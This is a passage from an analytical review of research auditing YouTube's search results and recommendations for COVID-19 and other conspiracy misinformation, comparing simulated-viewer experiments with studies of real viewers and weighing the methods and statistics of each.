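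Overall, 60% of these results mentioned no misinformation, 22% debunked it and 14% mentioned it without taking a side. The remaining 4% either promoted it or were satire. The 5G query mostly returned debunking videos, and the microchip query mostly returned videos that mentioned no misinformation. Only two of the 14 queries returned any videos promoting misinformation, which made up about 10% of the results for each. They were the loaded "corona labor unfall" (corona lab accident) and the neutral "woher kommt das coronavirus" (where does the coronavirus come from).

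Both queries concern the origin of the virus, and part of the 10% comes from the Swiss team's definition of misinformation, which included the claim that the virus came from a laboratory. The three-minute rule probably lowers the figure, because a video that makes its false claim after ten minutes would count as harmless. The team acknowledged this when it found less misinformation on YouTube than on Google Search, where the students had read whole pages. On Google, up to 40% of the results for "corona-lüge" and "corona-diktatur" (corona dictatorship) promoted misinformation.

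Before each search, most of the Swiss viewers visited five websites that matched a political leaning from left to right, such as the sites of a newspaper, a party and three politicians. A control group visited none. These histories made no significant difference to the stance of the search results. But the viewers had done nothing on YouTube itself to signal their interests, so the result does not contradict the effect of 100 watched videos on Papadamou and colleagues' accounts.

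The same study followed recommendations from four seed videos, two about COVID-19 and two about the Holocaust. In each pair, one video presented misinformation and the other debunked it. The simulated viewers watched each video for 45 seconds, then moved to the top recommendation, and did this 50 times. The students labelled recommendations from the first 20 steps, and about 99% of those mentioned no misinformation. Many led to news, and others to university lectures, IT consultancy and a channel of Bud Spencer films. This is good evidence against a rabbit hole for someone who lets YouTube choose every next video. It is poorer evidence about committed viewers, because YouTube's ranking takes account of watch time and leaving after 45 seconds is a weak sign of interest.

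### The same searches from two countries

Jung and colleagues varied the location and gave their simulated viewers no watch history. Between 30 January and 9 February 2023, 12 bots ran 48 English queries, such as "bill gates vaccine chip" and "5g and covid19 link", from three cities in the United States and three in South Africa. How the team scored the results matters more than most of these details, and it also affects how to interpret the comparison between the two countries.

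Each video got a value *x* of +1 if it supported COVID-19 misinformation, −1 if it opposed it and 0 otherwise. For a list of *n* results, where *r* is a video's position, the score is

*S* = Σ *xᵣ* (*n* − *r* + 1) / (*n*(*n* + 1) / 2)

The formula gives higher positions more weight. In a list of ten, the top result counts for 10/55 of the score, or about 18%, and the last for 1/55, or about 2%. The score runs from −1, if every video opposes misinformation, to +1, if every video supports it. A score of zero can mean ten neutral videos or a mix of supporting and opposing videos that cancel out, so the score doesn't measure how many videos supporting misinformation a searcher would see.

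The team's main figure, that about 32% of top-ten results supported misinformation, covers four ways of sorting them. YouTube sorts by relevance by default, and the table shows that results in that order leaned against misinformation in both countries.

| Sorted by | United States | South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance (default) | −0.26 | −0.21 |
| View count | −0.17 | −0.16 |
| Upload date | 0.09 | 0.09 |
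| Rating | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Someone who typed one of these queries without changing the setting would therefore have seen better results than the 32% suggests. The results by upload date also help explain why a crawl that starts from the newest videos may begin with worse material than most searchers see.

Under the default setting, the South African score was higher than the American one in every comparison, and Jung and colleagues described the effect as large. But their measure of effect size reflects how consistently one group scores above the other, and the average gap was only 0.05, about the same as replacing one debunking video with a neutral one in every second list of ten. South African bots also scored worse on 5G (−0.42 against −0.46), Bill Gates (0.02 against 0.01) and vaccine contents (−0.26 against −0.30). The 5G gap is troubling because people had burned phone towers in South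 Africa, but a difference of 0.04 is unlikely to have changed what many searchers believed.

The subject of the search mattered far more than the country. Under all four settings, the 5G results opposed misinformation and the results about biological weapons supported it, with average scores for the latter of 0.45 in the United States and 0.44 in South Africa. Searches about a laboratory leak also scored above zero, even though the team did not count the leak theory as misinformation. Together with the two Swiss queries, this suggests that YouTube's search results were weak on the virus's origin. By 2022 and 2023, YouTube had long banned videos linking 5G to COVID-19, so neither study can show what the same searches returned in April 2020.

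### Making a bubble and undoing it

A filter bubble forms when recommendations become uniform because they follow what the viewer has watched. Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021), in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, tried to create bubbles and then get out of them. In March 2021, their simulated viewers watched 40 videos promoting a false theory and then 40 debunking it, stopping each video after 30 minutes at most. After every second video, the simulated viewers ran five searches on the subject, waiting 20 minutes after each search so that it would not affect the next.

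The team ran this experiment ten times for each of five theories, including the claim that vaccines cause diseases such as autism. It settled on 40 videos because in a pilot it had sometimes detected a bubble after 20 and sometimes only after 30 or more. The researchers labelled the videos themselves. When two of them labelled the same videos, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.815, compared with 0.14 for the crowd workers in the pseudoscience study. The table shows the first ten recommendations beside the vaccine videos at three points.

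| Videos about vaccines | Start | After 40 promoting videos | After 40 debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting misinformation | 2% | 13% | 0% |
| Debunking misinformation | 12% | 9% | 37% |

Each percentage describes roughly 200 recommendations, so the number of promoting videos rose from about four to about 26 and then fell to zero. The increase was statistically significant, as was the increase for theories about the attacks of 11 September 2001, where the promoting share rose from 14% to 43% and then fell to 13%. Watching false videos did not significantly change the recommendations about the flat earth or chemtrails, the theory that aircraft trails contain harmful chemicals. Recommendations about the moon landing moved slightly towards debunking.

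The experiment gives stronger evidence about creating the bubble than about undoing it. The team recorded the recommendations beside whatever its viewers were watching. That was a promoting video both at the start and after the 40 promoting videos, so a change between the two points probably reflects the watch history. After the second 40, the viewers were watching debunking videos, and YouTube would tend to suggest more debunking beside those even to someone with no history. The fall from 13% to 0% therefore combines the effects of the new history and the current video. Recording recommendations beside the same reference video each time, as Papadamou and colleagues did in their 22-video test, would have separated the two.

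Search results avoid this problem because the queries stayed the same. The score for vaccine searches, on the scale that Jung and colleagues later used, was −0.60 at the start, −0.63 after the anti-vaccine videos and −0.68 after the debunking ones. So watching anti-vaccine videos did not make the search results worse, and watching debunking videos improved them a little. A viewer in the vaccine bubble could have got out by using the search box. *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles* (2022), the journal version of the study, describes the same sequence of entering a bubble and trying to burst it.

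### Vaccine recommendations before and during the pandemic

The design came from Eslam Hussein, Prerna Juneja and Tanushree Mitra, who had tested the same five theories in mid-2019 with 150 accounts. According to Tomlein and colleagues, Hussein's team found that a viewer's demographics and location within the United States affected personalisation only once the account had a watch history. Tomlein and colleagues reused the earlier team's videos, search terms and scoring to compare their results with those from 2019.

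The researchers expected an improvement because YouTube had promised to recommend less harmful content, but recommendations about vaccines got worse. After a simulated viewer watched a series of anti-vaccine videos, the share of the first six recommendations that promoted anti-vaccine claims rose from 1% in 2019 to 8% in 2021, and the share that debunked them fell from 29% to 9%. The first recommendation changed even more. The chance that it debunked those claims fell from 77% to 19%, and the chance that it promoted them rose from 1% to 11%. Recommendations about the moon landing improved significantly, and changes on the other three theories were not significant.

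The first recommendation matters most for a viewer who lets autoplay run, so the drop in debunking videos from 77% to 19% is the most worrying number in the comparison. It does not show that YouTube relaxed its rules, though. The team suspected that new videos about COVID-19 had displaced the older debunking ones, which fits the increase in neutral videos from 22% to 70%. The methods also differed, since the 2019 accounts watched 20 videos instead of 40 and the earlier team ran each test once instead of ten times.

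YouTube's policy may have contributed, because in March 2021 the company had not yet extended its ban on vaccine misinformation beyond COVID-19. It still allowed the old claim that vaccines cause autism, which featured in the experiment. Neither experiment included the 5G theory, and COVID-19 conspiracy theories appeared only when an anti-vaccine video mentioned them. The vaccine bubble is the best evidence that YouTube's recommendations could reinforce a taste for anti-vaccine videos during the pandemic, but it formed around theories older than COVID-19.

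### Politics, and signals from other websites

In a 2023 study, Muhammad Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 simulated viewers to examine political recommendations. A sample that large can detect differences that three accounts cannot, and one odd account is less likely to determine the result. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) reports that the study found YouTube recommended videos matching the ideology of partisan viewers. This supports the view that YouTube responds to watch history, but a preference for left-wing or right-wing news is different from belief in a conspiracy theory about microchips. YouTube also had no reason to suppress ordinary partisan videos as it did COVID-19 misinformation, so the size of the political effect can't be assumed to apply to COVID-19 conspiracy videos.

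YouTube may know more about a viewer than their watch history. Google collects information from other websites that use its services, and its privacy policy allows it to use this for recommendations. Someone who had read about 5G and the virus on a news site, but had never watched a video on the subject, could in principle have found one on their home page.

Chouaki and colleagues tested this possibility with 100 simulated viewers who were not logged in to Google. Each watched a sports video first, because YouTube's home page stays empty until a visitor has watched something. Different groups then read 20 news articles a day for five days, either from across the political spectrum or tagged as misinformation by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, while a control group read none. The viewers returned to the home page after each session. The team ran the experiment in Google Chrome, which allowed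 tracking, and in Brave, a browser that blocks it.

To measure misinformation, the team compared the title and transcript of each recommended video with false claims from PolitiFact's archive. A language model converted each text into a list of numbers, and the team calculated the cosine similarity between the lists, which is higher for texts with similar meanings. The average similarity rose by 0.0134 in Chrome after the reading but did not rise in Brave.

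The result suggests that YouTube may use such signals, but the effect is very small, and the team described it as preliminary. A news report or fact-check about a false claim would also resemble that claim, so a rise in similarity doesn't necessarily mean more misinformation. The browsers also differ in more than tracking. Because the team ran the audit years after the pandemic, it cannot show what YouTube did with such signals in 2020. Still, the result raises the question of whether a clean browser is a good baseline, since a real person without an account may carry a history from other sites.

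### Invented histories

Unlike real viewers, simulated viewers can be alike in everything except what they have watched, so a difference that recurs across enough accounts must come from how YouTube responds to the history. Papadamou and colleagues, however, had only one account of each kind. Repeating a search 50 times with the same account averages out changes from one visit to the next, but not a peculiarity of the account itself. In the pilot by Tomlein and colleagues, identical viewers shared only about 70% of their recommendations, so that team used ten viewers for each theory.

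Researchers invented these watch histories. The pseudoscience account had watched 100 pseudoscience videos and nothing else, but most people who watch such videos presumably also watch music, football or cooking. The mixed account is probably closer to a curious viewer, and on COVID-19 it got the same 0.7% as a clean browser. Finding out how many people have a history like either account's would require data on real viewers. Researchers can make simulated histories more realistic by copying them from actual people.

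The invented history also provides a second baseline for measuring amplification. Pseudoscience made up 9.8% of the home page for the account with a pseudoscience history and 1.9% for the clean browser, so *A* is about 5.2 when the clean browser is the baseline. When the baseline is the account's own history, which was 100% pseudoscience, *A* is about 0.1. The first ratio is consistent with the charge that YouTube gives people more of what they have already watched, and the second with the defence that it gives them much less of it than they have chosen. Neither baseline shows what a person would have watched without recommendations.

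The simulated viewers made no choices of their own. Papadamou and colleagues' accounts clicked at random among ten suggestions, the Swiss viewers always took the top one, and Tomlein and colleagues' viewers worked through a fixed list whatever YouTube suggested. None of them liked a video, subscribed to a channel or left a comment. The random clicker's 2.1% would therefore be too low for someone who picks out conspiracy videos, since each choice makes YouTube more likely to suggest another, and too high for someone who avoids them.

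## What real viewers were shown

Simulated viewers have invented histories and follow fixed rules, so several teams have collected the recommendations that YouTube gave to real people. In the main study on COVID-19 vaccines, people tried to get from a health video to an anti-vaccine one by clicking only on recommendations, and most failed. Other researchers recorded what volunteers saw or complained about in their own browsers. None of these studies measured how often YouTube recommended COVID-19 conspiracy theories.

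### Hunting for an anti-vaccine video

Ng and colleagues had participants search for anti-vaccine videos as a game. Each participant opened the same 38-second World Health Organization video, "Typical side effects of the COVID-19 Vaccines", and clicked on the recommendation that looked most likely to be anti-vaccine. Anyone who reached an anti-vaccine video won and could stop, while the others clicked again from the new page. Participants saved a copy of each of the first five pages, with at least 20 recommendations on each.

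Between December 2021 and February 2022, 33 people from a WHO training course on health misinformation and from elsewhere in the United Nations took part. Another 80 participants were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who were paid $5 each to play in February and August 2022. The team compared the recommendations both groups received with those from its automated paths through the related-videos API and a clean browser, which always followed the first suggestion. A classifier labelled all 27,074 recommendations.

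| | WHO and UN | US workers | API | Clean browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths | 33 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Recommendations | 3,652 | 7,422 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Distinct videos | 46% | 41% | 10% | 23% |
| Pro-vaccine share at later hops | about 40% | slightly lower | 10% to 20% | under 10% |
| Found no anti-vaccine video in five hops | 29 of 33 | 64 of 80 | n/a | n/a |

The average share of anti-vaccine videos stayed well below 6% at every step. For the WHO and UN group, the pro-vaccine share rose from 22.5% beside the first video to about 40% later. By contrast, about 90% of recommendations on the automated paths were unrelated to vaccines by the later hops.

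Three of the WHO and UN participants said they had found an anti-vaccine video. The paper gives this as 12%, but three out of 33 is 9%. Four would be 12%, and would also account for the one participant missing from the paper's totals. Among the American workers, 16 out of 80 (20%) said they had found one. Because the groups are small, the margins of error run from roughly 3% to 24% for the WHO and UN participants and 13% to 30% for the Americans, so the difference may be due to chance.

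The low success rate is informative because participants were trying to find anti-vaccine videos. Each was shown about 100 recommendations, 20 on each of five pages. If 2% of recommendations had been anti-vaccine, and each had been an independent draw, about 87% of participants would have been shown at least one. If participants had recognised and clicked on every anti-vaccine video they were shown, a 20% success rate would imply that only about one recommendation in 450 was anti-vaccine.

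But the participants probably missed some. Many were unsure whether the videos they had watched counted, and creators who want to avoid deletion use phrases such as "health freedom" or call the vaccine "that thing". The true share is probably between one in 450 and the 6% ceiling.

### People chose and programs did not

Ng and colleagues concluded that watch history significantly affects recommendations, and that the API and a clean browser are poor substitutes for real users. But people and programs also had different tasks. Someone looking for anti-vaccine videos clicks on videos about vaccines. YouTube bases the up-next list partly on the current video, so the next page would contain more vaccine videos, most of them favourable to vaccines. A program that takes the top suggestion regardless of subject can leave the topic after one or two recommendations. People and programs could therefore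 have received very different lists even if no participant had a watch history.

Only the first page allows a fair comparison, because everyone had the same video open and nobody had made a choice yet. The team could have separated the effect of personalization from that of participants' choices by asking some participants to play the same game in a clean browser.

*MythTriage*, a 2025 study of opioid myths, found the same drift when it followed recommendations for five levels. The share of myth-supporting videos fell from 4.9% at the first level to 0.3% at the fifth, and the share opposing the myths fell from 16.4% to 1.3%. Among videos that took a side, the supporting share fell only from 23% to 19%, so most of the decline happened because YouTube recommended videos on other subjects. Meanwhile, the share of recommendations beside myth-supporting videos that led to more of them rose from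 12.7% to 22.2%. The overall share of myth-supporting videos can therefore fall while the few viewers who stay on the topic see more of them.

Ng and colleagues suggested that YouTube follows a "blockbuster" strategy, recommending videos that are already popular across the site instead of leading people to fringe content. Their evidence was that videos on the automated paths were usually longer and more popular than those shown to people.

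The most frequent irrelevant videos support this less well. In the clean browser, two of the top three were medical lectures by the channel Ninja Nerd, on seizures and on reading heart traces, with 492,000 and 873,000 views. A system that promoted hits would be unlikely to move to these from the WHO video, which had over four million views. The algorithm may instead have kept to health topics and favoured long videos, because YouTube's ranking rewards watch time. Both explanations count against the idea that this video led viewers into a rabbit hole, but only a preference for hits would also draw viewers of other subjects towards the mainstream.

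### One trusted seed, late in the pandemic

All 193 paths started from a single WHO video, on a subject where YouTube ranks authoritative sources higher. Someone who arrived through a friend's link to an anti-vaccine interview would have started in a different part of the recommendation graph. *Accounting for Personalization in Personalization Algorithms* used simulated viewers, and those that first watched conspiracy videos quickly got a much larger share of them in their recommendations. The game also ended at the first anti-vaccine video, so it can't show what YouTube would have gone on to recommend to someone who kept watching such videos.

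The players probably did not have such a history. Most of the training course's students were mid-level or senior public health professionals, whose accounts presumably contained plenty of reliable health information. The American workers were probably closer to ordinary viewers, but the team did not try to recruit people who already distrusted vaccines.

By the time the game began, YouTube had been deleting false claims about COVID-19 vaccines for over a year, and Ng and colleagues suggest that this may explain their result. Their audit measured the combined effect of recommendations and deletions, so a low share of anti-vaccine videos doesn't show how the algorithm treated them while they were still on the site. Medical Xpress' *Study* (2023), a university press release on the research, was headlined "No evidence that YouTube promoted anti-vaccine content during COVID-19 pandemic", but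 the team collected no data from the first 20 months of the pandemic, when the theories about 5G and microchips became popular.

All the participants spoke English, and Ng and colleagues warn that YouTube may moderate vaccine videos less effectively in other languages.

### A browser extension in March 2020

*YTTREX* (Sanna, Romano and colleagues, 2020) used a browser extension, a small program that runs inside the browser, to automatically copy the YouTube pages that volunteers saw. On 25 and 26 March 2020, when YouTube still allowed videos linking 5G to COVID-19, Tracking Exposed, the group behind the extension, asked volunteers to open five BBC videos about COVID-19, in Chinese, Spanish, English, Portuguese and Arabic, and to wait ten seconds on each. Sixty-eight people took part.

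Of the distinct videos YouTube recommended to the volunteers, 57% appeared only once and about 17% more than five times. For volunteers logged in to Google, the API returned 11% of the videos they were recommended. Sanna and colleagues took this as proof that filter bubbles exist and that viewers might lack shared information about the virus.

The 11% is a serious problem for crawls that used the API, but the 57% is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts each video once, however many people were offered it. Suppose YouTube recommended six videos to one person each and four others to 20 people each. Then 60% of the videos would appear only once, but they would make up just six of the 86 recommendations, and most people would see much the same list. Some of the variation was also noise, since YouTube changes the list beside a video from one request to the next, even for visitors it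 has no data on. The team had no group of identical browsers to measure that noise.

Sanna and colleagues also proposed measuring filter bubbles with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every video is recommended equally often and approaches 1 when a few videos get almost all the recommendations. This doesn't work as a measure of personalisation, because the coefficient would be 0 whether all 68 volunteers got the same 20 videos or completely different lists. Each video would appear 68 times in the first case and once in the second.

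The team began the study doubting that YouTube was removing COVID-19 conspiracy theories effectively, and suspecting that it did better in English than in other languages. They didn't label the videos, so they couldn't test either idea. But they published their database, which includes the title and channel of every recommended video. With 20 recommendations beside each of five videos, 68 people would produce up to 6,800 recommendations. Someone could still label the recommended videos and estimate how often YouTube recommended conspiracy videos to real people in March 2020, although only beside BBC videos.

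Another method is data donation, in which viewers download the record that Google keeps of their activity and give it to researchers. A donated history can include viewing on phones and televisions, which a computer's browser extension misses, and can go back years before the study began. But it lists the videos people watched, not the ones YouTube recommended. Researchers can use it to measure exposure, but they would also need saved recommendation lists to work out what YouTube promoted.

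### The videos volunteers regretted

Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) relied mainly on complaints from viewers. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, had campaigned since 2019 for YouTube to be more open about its algorithm. Its RegretsReporter extension let people report any video they wished they hadn't watched, without defining what counted as a regret. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 37,380 people in 190 countries installed it, and 1,662 of them submitted 3,362 reports.

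YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos. Mozilla presented this as evidence that "the algorithm is the problem", but it also cited YouTube's estimate that recommendations produce at least 70% of watch time. If recommendations also accounted for about 70% of the videos that volunteers watched, about 70% of the reports would have concerned recommended videos even if those videos were no worse than others.

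A better comparison is the rate of reports for each way of reaching a video. Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 videos they reached through recommendations and 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching. Mozilla described the first rate as 40% higher, although the rounded figures give 45%. Recommended videos may have been worse, but people may also be quicker to report a video they didn't ask for. In 43.3% of the cases with enough data to judge, the reported recommendation was unrelated to what the volunteer had just been watching.

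Research assistants at the University of Exeter reviewed 1,141 of the reports and decided that about 12% of the videos should not have been on YouTube or should not have been recommended. Among those videos, 14% of the English ones were about the pandemic, compared with 36% of those in other languages. Mozilla's examples include a Slovak video calling the pandemic a hoax, which had over 300,000 views, and a Portuguese livestream defending conspiracy theories about the virus.

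The gap suggests that studies in English underestimate the problem elsewhere, but 12% of 1,141 is only about 140 videos, split between all the languages. The English figure may also be low because the study covered the 2020 US election, which gave English speakers other videos to report. Several of Mozilla's English examples allege election fraud. If, for example, 14 of 100 English reports concerned the pandemic and 40 concerned the election, removing the election reports would raise the pandemic share to 14 of 60, or 23%, even though volunteers had seen the same number of pandemic videos.

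Mozilla also calculated that volunteers in countries where English is not the main language made 17.5 reports per 10,000 videos watched, against 11.0 in English-speaking countries. These rates measure how often volunteers reported videos, not how often they saw bad ones. If volunteers in two countries each saw 20 misleading videos per 10,000, but reported one in ten in the first and one in 20 in the second, the first country's rate would be twice as high. Mozilla acknowledged that cultural differences in reporting might explain some of the gap.

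The volunteers had also selected themselves by installing a tool for criticising YouTube's algorithm, but over 95% of them never used it to report anything. Mozilla stopped counting a volunteer's viewing after 56 days without a report, which made the rates higher than if it had counted everyone's viewing throughout.

Other researchers have limited ability to correct for this because Mozilla's data is available only in aggregate, without user profiles, according to *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), a paper on unwanted recommendations. The paper instead used data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. About 29% of the Kuaishou users had pressed a "report" or "do not recommend" button at least once in a month, while only 4.4% of Mozilla's volunteers filed a report in ten months. The buttons and audiences were different, but the size of the gap suggests that the number of complaints depends heavily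 on how people are asked to complain.

### Who watched alternative and extremist channels

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2023), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recorded viewing with a browser extension instead of relying on complaints. They paid 1,181 Americans, recruited through the polling company YouGov, to install it. From 21 July to 31 December 2020, it logged the pages participants visited and saved copies of YouTube video pages, including the recommendations. Ng and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the study, wrote that the extension had recorded only the videos people chose, but that version already included over four million recommendations.

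Chen and colleagues studied political channels, not COVID-19. They combined lists from earlier research to identify 322 "alternative" channels, which presented discredited views as unfairly marginalised, and 290 "extremist" ones. The alternative channels included Joe Rogan's and Candace Owens's, and the extremist ones included that of David Duke, a white supremacist.

About 15% of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel and 6% watched one from an extremist channel, compared with 44% for mainstream news channels. An estimated 1.7% of participants (about 20 of the 1,181) accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6% (about seven people) accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist ones.

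In the preprint of the study (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022), the heaviest viewers of alternative channels spent a median of 29 hours a week on YouTube as a whole, compared with 0.2 hours for all participants. Resentment measured two years earlier also predicted how much people watched these channels. In the team's model, the estimate was 0.4 minutes a week for people with the lowest score for hostile sexism and 383 minutes for those with the highest, although the range around the second estimate was 76 to 1,933 minutes.

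Most of the views came from subscribers. About 6% of participants watched alternative videos and subscribed to at least one alternative channel, and they produced 93% of the views. Another 9% watched without subscribing to any. For extremist channels, about 3% of participants watched and subscribed, about 3% watched without subscribing, and subscribers produced 85% of the views. To measure how often YouTube led non-subscribers to these channels, the team counted the visits that met four conditions, adding one condition at a time.

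| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| Came from a less extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| Did not subscribe to the recommended channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| Did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The last row represents roughly 100 visits by about 35 people. Chen and colleagues treated these results as a lower bound. They extracted 8.3 million recommendations, at about 18 per page, so they had recommendation lists for around 460,000 of the 1.1 million video views. If they could detect a followed recommendation only when they had the list, the real share would be more than twice as high, but still only about one visit in 4,000. The test also left out the home page, where Papadamou and colleagues had found the strongest effect of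 watch history for their pseudoscience account.

The last two conditions exclude subscribers, which makes sense if subscribing shows what a person wants, but a recommendation may have led that person to subscribe, perhaps before YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, a 2025 paper, makes the same point about the study, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge it. Their data can show that recommendations led few new viewers to these channels in late 2020, but not how the existing audience had formed.

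The sample also covered only Chrome and Firefox on computers, so it missed everyone watching on phones. Even after weighting, 51% of those who installed the extension were Democrats, compared with 37% of everyone surveyed, and 19% had voted for Donald Trump in 2016, compared with 33%. Since most of the alternative and extremist channels were on the right, the study may have missed some of their most committed viewers.

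### The same project, two messages

Ng and colleagues cited an earlier version, a report for the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism and other forms of hate. In that report, *Exposure to Alternative & Extremist Content on YouTube*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues called exposure "disturbingly common". They found that 22.1% of participants had watched an alternative channel and 9.2% an extremist one, compared with 15% and 6% in the later journal article. The figures aren't directly comparable because the report used the browser histories of 859 people going back to April 2020, while the article used a larger group and a later period.

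The main change was that the team could now see subscriptions. In the report, 37.6% of the recommendations beside alternative videos led to other alternative videos, and the researchers couldn't tell whether YouTube had chosen them because people subscribed to the channels. The article's figure was higher, at 47.9%, but its conclusion was milder because subscribers accounted for about two-thirds of the cases in which someone followed a recommendation to an alternative video. Olson (2023) writes in *Subscriptions Drive Views of Extremist Videos on YouTube* that Representative Anna Eshoo cited the earlier report at a March 2021 hearing where the chief executives of Facebook, Google and Twitter testified.

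The report also has figures on how people use recommendations, which help in judging other audits. Participants followed a recommendation about 19% of the times they were shown a list, and took the top one about 10% of the time. If each choice were independent, someone would follow five recommendations in a row about once in 4,000 tries. Real viewers probably do it more often, because they keep clicking in some sessions and leave after one video in others. Still, automated audits that follow five or ten recommendations in a row simulate unusual sessions, and those that always take the top one simulate even rarer ones.

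None of this gives a figure for COVID-19 conspiracy videos. The lists of channels came from research on politics, so a wellness channel claiming that vaccines contain microchips would have counted as "other", along with music and cooking channels. Many Americans told pollsters that they believed the microchip story, so the audience for such claims may also have been broader than the few people who watched extremist channels. Chen and colleagues have saved pages from the second half of 2020, when that story was spreading, and could relabel the recommended videos by content to measure how many real viewers were offered videos promoting it. Outsiders can't easily do this because the team has withheld the raw browsing data to protect participants' privacy.

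## Where the audience came from: algorithm, viewer choice or other sites

Chen and colleagues found that subscribers produced most views of alternative and extremist channels, but those subscribers must first have found the channels somehow. Researchers disagree about whether YouTube's algorithm caused people to watch conspiracy videos they would not otherwise have seen, or mostly delivered videos that people were looking for or had reached from other sites. For political videos, the evidence since 2019 supports the second view. For COVID-19, there is good evidence that Facebook posts led people to false videos on YouTube, but nobody outside the company has measured what share of the audience for 5G or microchip videos came from recommendations.

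### The case for the algorithm as driver

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalising instruments of the 21st century". Noahpinion's *The YouTube Nazi Panic was just another moral panic*, an essay critical of her view, quotes her reasoning that the algorithm is meant to keep people watching and seems to have learned that they like videos more extreme than the ones they started with.

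Some of her evidence came from Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who later co-wrote the study by Faddoul and colleagues. After the 2016 US presidential election, Chaslot published an analysis of what YouTube had recommended to people who searched for the candidates. According to The Markup's *Investigating YouTube's Ideological "Rabbit Hole"* (2022), over 80% of the recommended videos favoured Donald Trump, whether people had searched for him or for Hillary Clinton. Their searches don't easily explain this result, but it doesn't prove amplification either, because most of the election videos on the site may have favoured Trump.

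The driver view relies on feedback, since each click changes what YouTube predicts the viewer will click next. In a hypothetical example, one suggestion in 20 is a conspiracy video, and the viewer is twice as likely to pick it as any other suggestion. If each new list has the same proportion of conspiracy videos as the viewer's latest picks, their share of the list rises from 5% to 10%, 17%, 30%, 46% and 63% in five rounds. If the list had stayed at 5%, the viewer would have picked conspiracy videos only about 10% of the time.

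Both sides could cite this result, since the viewer's mild taste for conspiracy videos started the process and the algorithm then made them most of what the viewer saw. In the same example, a demotion that halved the odds of YouTube suggesting a conspiracy video in every round would keep the share of such videos in the list at 5%.

Supporters of the driver view also point to how much viewing starts from a recommendation. YouTube estimates at least 70% of watch time, while Yesilada and Lewandowsky, in their *Systematic review*, estimate 30% of views. Both could be true at once only if people watched recommended videos more than five times as long as other videos, so the figures probably describe different years.

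Neither figure measures the causal effect of recommendations. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) uses the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. The shopper might have searched for a hat anyway, so crediting the click to the recommender overstates its effect, possibly by a large amount. Similarly, someone who already believes the 5G theory and clicks on a recommended interview with David Icke might have searched for it anyway.

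### The case for viewers and creators

Munger and Phillips (2022) proposed in *Right-Wing YouTube* that supply and demand explain politics on the site, an argument they first circulated in 2019. They argued that the supply of alternative political videos grew because anyone can post on YouTube, making money there is easy, and video is easier to produce than text and has more impact. They said the demand came from viewers dissatisfied with the established media. They called the theory of radicalisation by algorithm "incomplete, and potentially misleading", according to Slashdot's *Maybe It's Not YouTube's Algorithm That Radicalizes People*, which summarises a WIRED report.

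Their argument concerns right-wing politics, but it is easy to apply to the pandemic. In early 2020 millions of people wanted to know where the virus came from and who was to blame, and scientists could not yet tell them much. People like Icke had confident answers and could post them for free. On this view, the audience for the 5G theory would have existed whatever YouTube recommended.

Yesilada and Lewandowsky object that this account of viewer choice leaves out autoplay, which YouTube turns on by default. The objection is fair in principle, but the Swiss simulated viewers always took the top suggestion and hardly ever reached misinformation, so by 2022 autoplay seems to have led viewers away from it.

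The conduit view also draws on *Algorithmic Extremism*, by Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019). They labelled 816 political channels, most with over 10,000 subscribers, and recorded the recommendations beside the channels' videos every day. They assumed that each viewer saw ten recommendations. To estimate how often viewers of channel A saw a recommendation for channel B, they multiplied A's views by ten and by the share of A's recommendations that led to B. If A had 1,000 views and a fifth of its recommendations led to B, the estimate was 2,000 impressions. They then compared this with the estimate for recommendations from B to A.

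This comparison implicitly uses the views each kind of channel already has as its baseline. If YouTube recommended every category in proportion to its views, the flows of recommendations between any two categories would be equal in both directions. Ledwich and Zaitsev instead found large net flows towards mainstream news and partisan channels such as CNN and Fox News. Channels that regularly promoted conspiracy theories did worst of all 13 categories and received almost no recommendations. Viewers of those channels received 5.5 million more recommendations for partisan right-wing videos than viewers of partisan right-wing videos received for conspiracy channels.

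The finding fits the fall in conspiracy recommendations that Faddoul and colleagues recorded in 2019. But that team labelled individual videos rather than channels, so they still found conspiracy videos recommended alongside the news. Ledwich and Zaitsev labelled whole channels, so they would not count a conspiracy video on a channel that mostly posts other things, and mixed channels were the ones that gained.

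### What anonymous data can't test

Ledwich and Zaitsev collected recommendations without an account or a viewing history. They called this their main limitation, but did not expect the algorithm to behave very differently for logged-in users, and concluded that YouTube steers people away from extremist videos. Sancho McCann, in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, replied that their data cover only people who are new to the site. Recommendation algorithms are meant to adapt to the individual, and YouTube's engineers have published descriptions of how theirs uses watch history.

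The objection is decisive against the broad conclusion, because Tufekci's argument was about people who keep watching, and a visitor without a history has not done so. Later experiments have also found the difference that Ledwich and Zaitsev doubted. Papadamou and colleagues found it on the home page of their pseudoscience account. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content*, which compared YouTube, Reddit and Gab, found that YouTube promoted extreme content to accounts that had interacted with far-right material.

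The narrower conclusion still holds. Someone who opened YouTube in 2019 with no history, or watched a mainstream political video in a clean browser, would rarely have been one click from a channel devoted to conspiracy theories. This is evidence against the claim that YouTube steered ordinary newcomers to such channels, but it doesn't show what YouTube recommended to people who had already watched a few conspiracy videos.

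### Arrivals from Facebook

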